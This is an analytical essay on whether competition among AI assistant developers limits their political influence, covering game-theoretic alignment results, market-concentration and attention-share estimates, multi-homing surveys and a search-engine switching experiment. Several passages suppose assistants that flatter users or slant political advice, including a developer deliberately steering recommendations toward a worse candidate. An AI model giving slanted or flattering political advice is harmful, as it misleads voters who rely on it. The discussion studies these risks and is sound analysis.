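The first theorem assumes that the user consults every assistant and reasons perfectly, and that an ideal adviser could teach her exactly which choice is best. She acts on what she learns no matter which firm taught her, so the proof above could use the same $\Delta u$ for both firms. In every equilibrium, she comes within $2\varepsilon$ of what the ideal adviser would give her. Correction is most effective here because a firm that hides something has to expect a rival to reveal it.

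The second theorem allows for a less calculating user. She doesn't question the assistants strategically, but simply tells them in each round how good she currently thinks each option is. She also makes mistakes when she chooses. If she rates option $a$ at $\mu_a$, she picks it with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda \mu_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda \mu_{a'}}},$$

where a higher $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. With $\lambda = 10$ and two options that she rates at 0.7 and 0.5, she picks the better one 88% of the time. Her mistakes cost her at most $\ln|\mathcal{A}|/\lambda$ on average, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of options, or about 0.07 here. In return, an ideal adviser only has to teach her roughly how good each option is.

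To show that an adviser could do this, Collina and colleagues assume that the user's knowledge and the assistants' knowledge are partial substitutes, as when the user and the assistants each have imperfect readings of the same thing. Their result also requires long conversations. By their formulas, a user with two options might need about 120 trillion rounds before her estimates were guaranteed a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the truth. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may do much better, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

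The third theorem covers a user who tries all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best. It requires no assumption about the facts or the length of the conversation. Any firm could win her over by offering ideal advice, and whichever firm stood to gain from that would do it, so in every equilibrium she again comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the ideal. This supports the optimists, because people who use only one assistant could still benefit from competition, provided they chose it well. Gradwohl and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, had already found that two advisers are enough for full information when the listener picks just one. But they assumed some chance that any given adviser shares the listener's aims completely, which Collina and colleagues do not need.

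### Tests on ethics, films and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues began to test whether real models satisfy the condition. To simulate the user, they had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 1,000 ethical scenarios from 0 to 100 under a prompt describing an ordinary person with common sense. They then reworded the prompt in 100 ways and treated each version as a separate, slightly misaligned provider. The best weighted mix of all 100 versions' ratings matched the simulated user's ratings with 52% less squared error than the best single version did.

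For films, the user's ratings were average scores from real people on the MovieLens site, and the best mix cut the error by 71%. When the weights did not have to sum to 1, the best fit used only about 18 of the 100 versions for ethics and 26 for films. A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single version, so a user who averages the answers of several assistants shouldn't expect these gains.

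The film and ethics versions all came from the same model, which makes them a poor stand-in for companies with different owners. The third test, which was closer to politics, compared nine language models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of four sets of topics. A mix of models consistently matched a person's opinions better than any single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

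This shows that mixing models beats choosing one, but the theorems require the remaining error to be small in the worst case, not just on average. A model's survey answers also don't directly measure its developer's aims. A company whose model gives moderate answers to Pew's questions might still care a great deal about one tax bill.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one assistant, using up to six providers and three sets of payoffs (one of them built from the film ratings). Each provider started with the policy it would choose as a monopolist, then they took turns changing their policies until none could gain by changing again. The user did better than the theorem's guaranteed minimum in all but a few cases, where she got exactly that minimum. In most cases, adding a second provider helped her a lot. If that held in real markets, a few rivals with different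 aims might be enough.

The simulated providers calculated their equilibrium, which people may not be able to do. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played the advisers and the listener. Adding a second adviser increased the information revealed and raised the listener's earnings, but did not produce the full disclosure that the theory predicted.

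### Many users, with personal or public assistants

The first paper models only one kind of user, but a real electorate contains people who want different things. Its sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), models many kinds of user. Each user picks one provider, and the outcome depends on whether providers can treat users differently. In the personalised game, a provider commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, much as an assistant with accounts and memory can adapt to each person. In the anonymous game, a provider must offer everyone the same rule, as with a downloadable model.

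The market alignment condition now has two parts. Each provider's aims must be a sum of separate terms, one for each user:

$$U_j \approx \sum_i \lambda_{j,i}\,F_{j,i}(a_i,y) + c_j.$$

Here $F_{j,i}$ is what provider $j$ wants from user $i$, for instance a vote for its favourite candidate, and $\lambda_{j,i}$ is how much it cares about that user. Each user's aims must also be close to a mix of what the providers want from her, again with no negative weights. If both parts hold, every user in the personalised game does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an ideal adviser who knew only what all the providers know. The condition need only hold for some group of providers, so other firms can enter with any bias without weakening the guarantee.

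In the anonymous game, the same condition is not enough. Collina and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, retold here with polling stations. Two voters, A and B, each have one right station out of ten. A voter gets 0.9 for going to the right station, 0.1 for staying at home, and 0.09 on average for guessing, so a voter without information stays at home. Firm A gets 1/3 if voter A finds her station and 2/3 if voter B stays at home. Firm B has the opposite preferences. Both firms know where the stations are.

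| Who learns the right station | Voter A | Voter B | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Only voter A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If each firm has to give everyone the same answers, it can't tell one voter where their polling station is without telling the other. Being helpful would lower either firm's payoff from 2/3 to 1/3, so both assistants stay useless. Personalised assistants let firm A tell only voter A, which raises its payoff from 2/3 to 1. Firm B does the same for voter B, so both voters find their stations, and the firms end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their own profits.

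The anonymous game has an equilibrium with useless answers, but it also has one in which both firms publish the locations, since neither can undo that by going silent. To rule out the bad outcome, Collina and colleagues need a stronger condition, under which each provider in some group has aims that are a mix of the users' aims, and every user is given some weight by at least one provider in the group. They also assume that each of those providers has a policy that is best for all users at once, such as revealing everything it knows. A user then loses at most $2\varepsilon/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest weight any of these providers gives her, so she has almost no protection if they all nearly ignore her.

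They tested both conditions on Pew data from 2017 and 2021, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Fitting errors were 30–40% larger for the stronger condition. For political ideology, the multiplier $1/\lambda$ for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst model. Even with a multiplier of 7, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models reduced the multiplier by orders of magnitude. When they fitted the weaker condition, very conservative people were consistently the hardest ideological group to match, so their guarantee is the weakest even with personalised assistants.

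The two games also differ in how a new user affects the others. In the personalised game, everyone else keeps their guarantee even if the newcomer's aims don't fit the condition. In the anonymous game, one newcomer whom a provider would rather keep uninformed can be enough to make that provider withhold information from everyone.

### What changes when the advice is about politics

These results answer several common objections to relying on competition. The providers' biases can be extreme, none of them has to share any user's aims, and users can make random mistakes or stick to one assistant. But users must be able to tell which assistant serves them best, and in politics that is very hard.

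A doctor who follows an assistant's advice can see whether her patients recover, but a voter who does the same never finds out how the losing candidate would have done in office. If the voter mistakes a flattering assistant for a good one, a firm can't win her over by switching to ideal advice, so it has no reason to switch and the proof fails. The second theorem doesn't cover this case, because it allows for random errors in choosing but not for false beliefs about how good the advice is. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users interpret what they hear correctly. That assumption is more plausible for facts a voter can look up, such as how a candidate voted on a bill, than for predictions about what a rent cap would do.

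Even a user who judged assistants perfectly might care too little about their political advice. People choose an assistant mostly for help with things like work, homework or recipes, and one vote almost never decides an election. Suppose good political advice accounts for 1% of what a user wants from an assistant. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 would be an excellent fit, but the permitted loss of $2\varepsilon$ would equal that entire 1%, so every assistant in the market could give her worthless political advice and the condition would still hold almost perfectly.

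The guarantee also depends on what users want, which may not be the truth. If a user enjoys having her beliefs confirmed, like the newspaper readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, an assistant that shares her aims will confirm them, and competition between personalised assistants will push them all towards this.

Another weak point is the theorems' assumption that a provider cannot change its conversation rule after users have chosen. This is fairly realistic for a model's parameters but not for its system prompt. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studied two experts who make no such commitment and whom a decision-maker consults one after the other. Consulting both was always worthwhile if their biases were opposed, and never if they leaned the same way. So the main lesson about which rivals help seems to hold without commitment. Full disclosure is harder to get, though,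 because in that model it required a longer debate in which the experts could rebut each other.

Elections also pool everyone's votes. In both papers by Collina and colleagues, a user's payoff depends on her own action and the state of the world, not on what other users do. But a woman who gets good advice and votes for flood defences can still be flooded if her neighbours were misled into voting against them. The sequel partly addresses this, because if the condition holds for every voter, her neighbours also get good advice, at least judged by what they want. If it fails for some of them, she can't fix the problem by switching to a better assistant, since that changes only her own vote. In a close election, a few percent of voters without a provider on the other side could decide the result for everyone.

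Pooled votes also cause a problem on the providers' side. The sequel requires each provider's aims to be a sum over users. This fits a firm that wants as many votes as possible for its candidate, but not an owner who only cares who wins, because the value of one vote then depends on all the others. If the owner's aim is scored 1 when the candidate gets at least two of three votes and 0 otherwise, any sum over users that approximates it has an error of at least 0.25. With 101 voters, the minimum error is 0.49, which is too large for the guarantee to mean anything.

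## How concentrated the use of AI assistants is

The guarantees that Collina and colleagues proved don't depend on market shares, because the users in their model can work out which assistant serves them best. Dilution of a developer's influence does depend on how widely people are spread among developers, and estimates of that spread vary greatly with what is counted. In 2026 ChatGPT had a little under half of the worldwide audience for AI assistants by one estimate, and more than four-fifths of the sessions by another.

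### Who owns and distributes the main assistants

OpenAI develops ChatGPT, Anthropic develops Claude, and the Chinese company DeepSeek develops the assistant of the same name. Google develops Gemini and distributes it through products that people already use, such as Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). Meta puts Meta AI inside its own apps. Most use of Microsoft's Copilot happens inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft 365, according to *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a monthly survey of web traffic by the marketing agency Momentic. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX now owns Grok because it acquired xAI, Grok's developer.

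AI apps far outnumber the developers whose models they run on. Ramzanali and Wheeler looked at the companies that the startup incubator Y Combinator took on in summer 2025. Nine in ten were building AI products, and nearly all of those products depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Their users therefore add to the reach of those three developers.

### Counting users, visits or sessions

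The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates how many people use each assistant on the web or in an app. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* gives its worldwide shares for May 2026 as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. That leaves 15.6% for Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Meta AI and the rest. (Someone who uses two assistants presumably counts once for each, or the shares would add up to more than 100%.)

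Competition authorities usually summarise such figures with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The three largest shares in May contribute $46.4^2+27.7^2+10.3^2\approx 3{,}026$. The remaining 15.6% adds almost nothing if it is split among tiny firms and about 60 if it is split among four equal ones, so the index is roughly 3,030 to 3,100. Dividing 10,000 by the index shows that the market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized providers.

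Graphite, another marketing agency, counts sessions, so a person who opens an app ten times a day adds ten to the total. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that Graphite estimated 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, out of 76 billion for six services, and that no rival reached 10%. With ChatGPT at 81%, the sum of the squared market shares is between 6,561 and about 6,740. By this measure, the market is about as concentrated as one with one and a half equal providers.

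The newest figures, from Momentic, cover visits to the websites of seven assistants in October 2026. ChatGPT had 56.6% of those visits, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%.

| What is counted | Largest shares | Index | Equal-sized providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, worldwide, May | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | 3,030–3,100 | 3.2–3.3 |
| Web visits, worldwide, October | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | 3,970 | 2.5 |
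| Web visits, US, October | ChatGPT 62.9%, Gemini 16.5%, Claude 14.8% | 4,460 | 2.2 |
| Web and app sessions, worldwide, September | ChatGPT over 81% | at least 6,560 | 1.5 |

All of these are far above 1,800, the level at which American merger law treats a market as highly concentrated. The 2023 merger guidelines returned to the lower thresholds of 1992, including this one, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025). The second Trump administration decided to keep the guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post. The guidelines also presume a merger unlawful if it significantly raises concentration and gives the combined firm more than 30% of the market. On the May figures, a merger of Gemini and Claude would add 571 points to the index and create a firm with 38% of the market.

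But the guidelines apply to mergers, not to a company that reaches 46% or 81% by attracting customers. The thresholds are also meant to protect customers from harms such as higher prices, so passing 1,800 doesn't show that a firm can sway an election.

The use of AI assistants has quickly become less concentrated, which is the best evidence in this section for the view that competition limits a developer's political influence. In February 2025, by Momentic's figures, ChatGPT had 76.5% of web visits and the concentration index was about 6,040. By October 2026 the index had fallen by a third. Claude's share of visits rose from 1.4% to 11.7% in that time, so a small developer can evidently become a large one. The trend hasn't been steady, though. ChatGPT's share fell to 53.7% in May 2026 and then recovered somewhat, mostly by taking visits from Gemini.

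### Why the estimates disagree so much

Part of the gap between 46% and 81% exists because ChatGPT's users spend more time with it. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts average use at about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these by the May audience shares gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time people spend with the three. This figure is rough because the minutes and the shares may not cover the same mix of apps and websites.

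Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter. That combined share is compatible with very different levels of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 2,700 if the three apps split the time evenly, but above 6,400 if ChatGPT alone had 80%. The figure also leaves out websites, where Claude is strong.

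Most of the remaining gap comes from the apps. Momentic and Graphite both rely on data from the same analytics firm, Similarweb, so one can subtract the web visits from Graphite's total to see what is left. ChatGPT had roughly 55 billion app sessions in September, against about 10 billion for its rivals, or 84%. The 81% figure therefore depends mainly on app data, which Graphite acknowledged in an earlier study, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, that it had no way to check. (The study also discloses that its author's firm profits if people believe AI search is large and growing.)

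The number of users is probably a better guide to an assistant's influence on elections than the number of sessions, because someone who opens ChatGPT fifty times a day has the same single vote as someone who opens Gemini once a week. Heavy use gives an assistant more opportunities to influence someone, but most of those sessions have nothing to do with politics. Sessions would be the better measure if influence built up with each political conversation, but none of these firms reports how many of those there are.

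Worldwide shares can also mislead, because no election is worldwide and shares differ between countries. About 44% of DeepSeek's web visits came from China in September, and it had only 1% of American visits in October. In the UK, ChatGPT had 68% of visits in September and the index was about 5,030. In Italy, Gemini led ChatGPT by 44.8% to 43.5%. Italy's index was about 3,960, almost the same as the worldwide one, although no assistant had a majority there.

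### What the estimates leave out

Graphite's and Momentic's figures both leave out Meta AI. In August it became the second-largest assistant app in the US, with 17.7% of daily users against Gemini's 17.2% and Claude's 14.4%, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Apptopia had reported a month earlier that people spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the Meta AI app, compared with 22 in ChatGPT. Apptopia's figures for Meta AI cover only its separate app, so they leave out the questions people ask it inside Meta's other apps.

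How powerful Musk appears also depends on the measure. Grok had 8.7% of daily US app users in June, according to Apptopia, but 2.6% of US web visits in October, according to Momentic.

The biggest omission is probably the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Similarweb finds them on nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Graphite counted 5.4 billion US assistant sessions a month around the end of 2025, equal to 34% of visits to search engines. That implies about 16 billion search visits a month, of which Google had around 87%. If four in ten of Google's visits included an AI summary, roughly 5.5 billion visits a month did, slightly more than the total number of assistant sessions.

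On that count, Google would have about half of the American total and ChatGPT a little over 40%. The calculation mixes data from different months and counts each visit as one search. It also gives a glance at a summary the same weight as a conversation, which surely overstates Google's share. Still, the developer with the most opportunities to shape political answers may not be the one with the most popular assistant.

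Assistants built into phones and computers cause a similar problem. Momentic warns that web visits understate Gemini's use because it is available throughout Android, and that they understate Copilot's use even more. When a phone maker builds in another company's model, a count of apps and websites may not attribute any of that use to the model's developer.

Even perfect figures would show only how people divide their time among AI products. They would not cover the time voters spend watching television, reading newspapers and talking to their friends.

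### Attention share and media power

The economist Andrea Prat's *Media Power* (2018) proposes a measure that starts with the voter instead of the market. It defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make electoral decisions they would not make if reporting were unbiased. The measure depends on attention share. If a voter follows $n$ sources and an owner controls $k$ of them, the owner has $k/n$ of that voter's attention. The owner's attention share, $a$, is the average of this fraction over all voters.

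Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where Do People Get Their News?*, show how attention share differs from ordinary market share. In one example, voters fall into three equal groups. The first group watches only one television channel, the second watches the rival channel and reads a newspaper, and the third reads the other newspaper and two websites. Every source reaches a third of voters and has half of its own market, but the first channel has an attention share of 1/3, the second channel 1/6, and each website 1/9. The first channel has the most power because its viewers use no other source.

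An early version of the paper, Prat (2015), derives the power index as follows. Candidates A and B are running, and under honest coverage a fraction $\sigma$ of news items favours B. In the simplest case each voter remembers one item and votes accordingly, so B gets a share $\sigma$ of the vote. Now an owner with attention share $a$ reports only items that favour A. B's share falls to $(1-a)\sigma$, and A can win as long as this is no more than one half. The best opponent that the owner can defeat therefore has $\sigma = 1/(2(1-a))$. With honest coverage that opponent would have won by a margin of $2\sigma-1$, so

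$$\text{power}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{a}{1-a}\right).$$

An owner with 20% of attention has a power index of 0.25, which means it could defeat a candidate who would otherwise have won by 62.5% to 37.5%. At 50% of attention, the index reaches 1 and the owner can get any candidate elected.

These numbers are so large because Prat was looking for an upper bound. Prat assumes that the owner cares only about winning and is willing to lose money and reputation, that voters don't suspect anything and don't drop a source that becomes biased, and that no other owner pushes in the opposite direction. The measure therefore leaves out correction and discipline, and shows only how much protection dilution gives on its own. Prat also assumes that voters divide their attention equally among their sources, and if they remember more than one item, the index can be higher or lower.

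Some voters will see through the bias. If a fraction $b$ of them are immune, the index becomes

$$\frac{(1-b)\,a}{1-(1-b)\,a}.$$

Prat chose a realistic $b$ using an earlier estimate of how much Fox News had changed votes, which implied that about 91% of voters were immune. With that value, an owner with 20% of attention could overturn a margin of about 1.8 points instead of 25.

The index gave a very different result for American news than the usual measure of concentration. On the usual measure, US radio, television stations and daily newspapers scored 545, 253 and 191, all too low to concern a competition authority. Yet in 2012 News Corp, which owned Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, could in the simplest worst case have overturned a margin of 22 points. There were hundreds of outlets, but most voters used only a few. According to LSE Business Review's *Information inequality makes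 voters vulnerable to manipulation* (2018), Fox News had especially high power for its size because its viewers used fewer other sources than most people do.

For AI assistants the correction goes the other way, at least for now. Haner's survey for Pew found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. If each of them uses one assistant and, at a guess, three other news sources, all assistants together have an attention share of 3.75%. If ChatGPT accounts for 46.4% of that, its attention share is 1.7% and its worst-case power is a margin of 1.8 points. If it accounts for 81%, the margin is 3.1 points. If 91% of voters are immune, these margins fall to between 0.2 and 0.3 points.

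In comparison, at least one media organisation in each of the 36 countries Kennedy and Prat studied had an attention share of 8% or more, according to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*. So political power can currently be modest in a market with an index of 3,000 or even 6,500, because television and newspapers dilute the leading assistant's influence far more than rival assistants do. This supports Zhang's emphasis on the external market.

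That protection would disappear if each voter got all their political information from one assistant, because attention share would then equal market share. A developer with 46.4% could overturn a margin of 87 points in Prat's worst case, and one with 81% could elect anybody. Even today, assistants may have more power than the calculation suggests, because they often summarise what newspapers report. Prat counted news aggregators as sources in their own right because whoever controls the selection can bias it, so a voter who reads three newspapers through ChatGPT would count as having one source.

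### If every voter followed an assistant's advice

Prat's index measures what a dishonest owner could do, but honest developers also make mistakes, and with many voters relying on the same assistant a single mistake could decide an election. A simple model shows how market shares affect both problems. Suppose there are two candidates and one is better. Every voter follows exactly one assistant and votes as it recommends. Each assistant independently picks the better candidate 60% of the time. (The part about using only one assistant is fairly realistic, since Apptopia found that 86% of US app users relied on a single one in the second quarter of 2026.)

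Take the May shares and treat the remaining 15.6% as a single assistant. ChatGPT plus any one of the others has a majority, and the other three can outvote ChatGPT only if they all agree. The better candidate therefore wins if ChatGPT is right and at least one other is too, or if ChatGPT is wrong and all the others are right:

$$0.6\,(1-0.4^3)+0.4\,(0.6^3)=0.648.$$

The majority is wrong 35% of the time. If OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT recommend the worse candidate, that would rise to 78%, because the better candidate would win only when the other three were all correct, which happens 21.6% of the time.

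| How voters are spread | Majority errs, all honest | Majority errs, largest misleads |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant has 81% | 40% | 100% |
| 46.4%, 27.7%, 10.3%, and 15.6% split among four | 38% | 95% |
| 46.4%, 27.7%, 10.3%, 15.6% | 35% | 78% |
| Italian web visits | 35% | 64% |
| Five equal assistants | 32% | 52% |
| Eleven equal assistants | 25% | 37% |

Dividing users among several developers helps a little against honest mistakes and much more against deliberate steering. Even with five equal developers, though, a single dishonest one raises the chance of a wrong result from 32% to 52%. Most antitrust lawyers would consider five equal competitors enough in many markets, but a fifth of the electorate is a large share to vote as a bloc.

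In the second row, splitting the small assistants into four independent ones lowers the concentration index but makes the outcome worse, because ChatGPT then needs only one small assistant on its side to reach a majority, while outvoting it requires all six others to be right. This result is fragile because it depends on ChatGPT being so close to 50%, but it shows that adding small competitors does little to check a leader with nearly half the users. The index can also be nearly the same where the balance of power is different. Italy's score is almost identical to the worldwide score for web visits, but worldwide ChatGPT has a majority and would decide alone, while in Italy any two of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude could outvote the third.

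The model assumes that the assistants' errors are independent. If all the assistants tended to make the same mistakes, the figures in the honest column would move back towards 40%, regardless of the number of assistants.

Full deference is also unrealistic. Many voters support the same party at every election and would ignore a recommendation to switch. Assistants often refuse to recommend a candidate. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, so they have another source of information. Van Green's survey found that in October only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms.

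Suppose that only those 8% deferred completely, that they were as likely to vote as anyone else, and that they would otherwise have split evenly between the candidates. A developer with 46.4% of them would control 3.7% of the votes and could move the margin by 3.7 points. With 81% of them, it could move the margin by 6.5 points. These figures are higher than those from Prat's index because people who defer completely give no weight to anything else they read. Both sets of figures are upper limits, but a much smaller shift could decide a close election, and 8% is a small enough share of adults that it could easily double by the next election.

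## Whether users compare assistants and leave a slanted one

Correction and discipline both require some users to compare assistants or be willing to leave one. Using one assistant regularly is called single-homing, and using several is called multi-homing. Estimates of how many people multi-home range from 14% to more than 80%.

### How many people use more than one assistant

Apptopia gives the low estimate of how many people use more than one assistant. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of American app users relied on a single assistant, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. Apptopia counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. The high estimate comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which surveyed 170 active users in late 2025. In the previous six months, 82% of them had tried two or more assistants and 53% had used at least three.

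Awan and colleagues recruited through Reddit forums about AI and through professional networks. Four-fifths of their respondents used AI daily and more than a quarter were software developers, so they probably know more assistants than most people do. The survey and Apptopia also use very different thresholds. Someone who tried Gemini once in July would count as a multi-homer in the survey until the new year, but would never count in Apptopia's data. Apptopia also tracks only phone apps, so it would miss someone who uses ChatGPT on her phone and Claude in a browser at work. Apptopia found more multi-homing when it counted anyone who had opened an app even once. Fortune (2026) reported in February that one in five users had several apps, apparently using that looser count.

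For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June and weighted the results to match the age and education of Americans who use AI. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but fewer relied on more than one. When asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, about 43% named at least two.

| What counts as using more than one | Who | Share |
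|---|---|---|
| Opening two apps at least five times in a month | US app users (Apptopia) | 14% |
| Relying on different assistants for different tasks | US AI users (Zou) | 43% |
| Having tried a second assistant | US AI users (Zou) | about 80% |
| Using two or more in six months | Recruits from technology forums (Awan and colleagues) | 82% |

The forum users are less unusual than they look. Awan and colleagues found that they had used an average of 2.8 assistants over six months. In Zou's survey, the shares of people who had used each of eight assistants in the past month add up to 292%, or 2.9 assistants per person. Zou's respondents came from an online survey panel and may also be keener on software than most people, but the average among chatbot users in the general public isn't much lower. The figures in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across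 age groups* (2026) add up to 116% of adults, and only about half of adults use chatbots, so that is roughly 2.3 per user. The threshold for what counts as use therefore probably explains more of the gap than the sample does: most users have tried several assistants, but far fewer rely on more than one.

Even Zou's 43% overstates how many people could catch a slanted answer. A programmer who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about everything else counts as multi-homing, but she asks only one assistant about politics. Claude is the main assistant for 33% of people who use AI for coding and for only 7% of users overall, so this kind of split must be fairly common. None of these surveys measured how many people put the same political question to two assistants. If the 8% of American adults who were using chatbots for information about the midterms multi-home at the same rate as other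 users, between 1% and 3.5% of adults regularly used a second assistant that might have helped them catch the first one's mistakes.

The figures give more reason to think that competition can discipline developers. Someone who has tried Gemini knows that there is an alternative and roughly how good it is, even if she hasn't opened it for months. If four in five users are in that position, a developer that annoys them can't count on them staying because they don't know its rivals.

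### What keeps people with one assistant

According to Sensor Tower data reported by Tech Digest, twice as many US Android users reach Gemini through the phone's own features as through the separate app. Many of those who use the built-in features may never have compared Gemini with another assistant. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Gemini rated switching as easiest, yet they were the least likely to use a second assistant for some of their tasks (38%, against 51% of Claude's main users). They could apparently leave easily, but they have little reason to consider it.

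Stored memory is another obstacle to switching, because an assistant with a record of a user's job, family and past questions can give her better answers than one that starts from nothing. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers will lose out if generative AI becomes another duopoly*, argues that Google and OpenAI added these features partly to make leaving harder, and compares them to the personal assistants whom executives keep for decades. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, point out that users can't reconstruct the history themselves, so their dependence on the provider grows as the history accumulates. Both arguments are plausible, but neither work measures how many people stay for this reason.

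Memory can also make a political comparison misleading. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, through its memory and custom instructions, and then asked it eight questions on other topics. Its answers changed to suit the politics it had inferred. Without the statements, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. A conservative who has used ChatGPT for a year and then tries a new assistant may therefore find the new one more left-wing, even if the two differ only in what they have stored about her.

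Habit seems to matter too. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. People may become attached to the first tool they learn, or those who have already left one assistant may be harder to please.

Apptopia compared the time users spent in their old app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one, for four pairs of assistants. In three pairs, users kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. Downloading a rival app is therefore a poor sign that a user is about to leave the old one.

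### An experiment with search engines

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested experimentally why people stay with a product that is easy to leave. They recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. They then assigned people at random to a control group or to one of three treatments:

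- One group simply had to choose a default search engine, with detailed help to set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users picked Bing.
- Another group received an offer of money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. At $10, 58% of Google users switched. When they then had to choose without payment, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing.
- The last group got $10 to make Bing their default for just two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody told them to switch back or helped them do it. Two weeks later 60% of those who had accepted were still using Bing, and after two months 46% were.

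About 19% of Google users (58% × 33%) chose Bing after an offer to try it, compared with 1.2% of those asked to choose without a trial. Most of that difference must come from experience with Bing, since both groups chose freely at the end. In the exit survey, 66% of those who actively chose to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

In the two-day group, 38% of those still using Bing at the end said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching takes negligible effort, but that 34% of users are persistently inattentive and would not switch even if they strongly preferred the alternative.

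A further test, closer to the problem of slant, used the extension to reverse the order of search results for some of the people paid to use Bing, putting the least relevant on top. These users noticed and rated Bing's quality lower. Yet Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. If people mostly put up with reversed search results, many seem unlikely to leave an assistant over a few selective caveats in its answers about tax.

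The experiment's findings apply best to AI assistants that come with another product, as Gemini does with Android and Copilot with Windows. Most ChatGPT users sought it out themselves, so they have already made the kind of active choice that the first group had to make. Stored memory also makes an assistant harder to leave than a search engine. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants were richer, whiter and better educated than American adults in general.

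The finding about experience probably carries over to assistants. In Zou's survey, 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of those who used it. Some of that gap exists because people choose assistants they already trust. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the offers at random. But if even part of the gap exists because people come to trust an assistant by using it, a rival can gain lasting users from any event that gets people to try it.

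### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon

The one large episode of people leaving an assistant for political reasons came in February 2026. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon and wanted it to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that strike without direct human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to label the company a national security risk, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Anthropic refused, and on Friday 27 February it lost the contract. President Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company" and ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology within six months. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

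Calls to "Cancel ChatGPT" spread on Reddit and X, along with guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports Sensor Tower's figures. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times the rate of the previous month. Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

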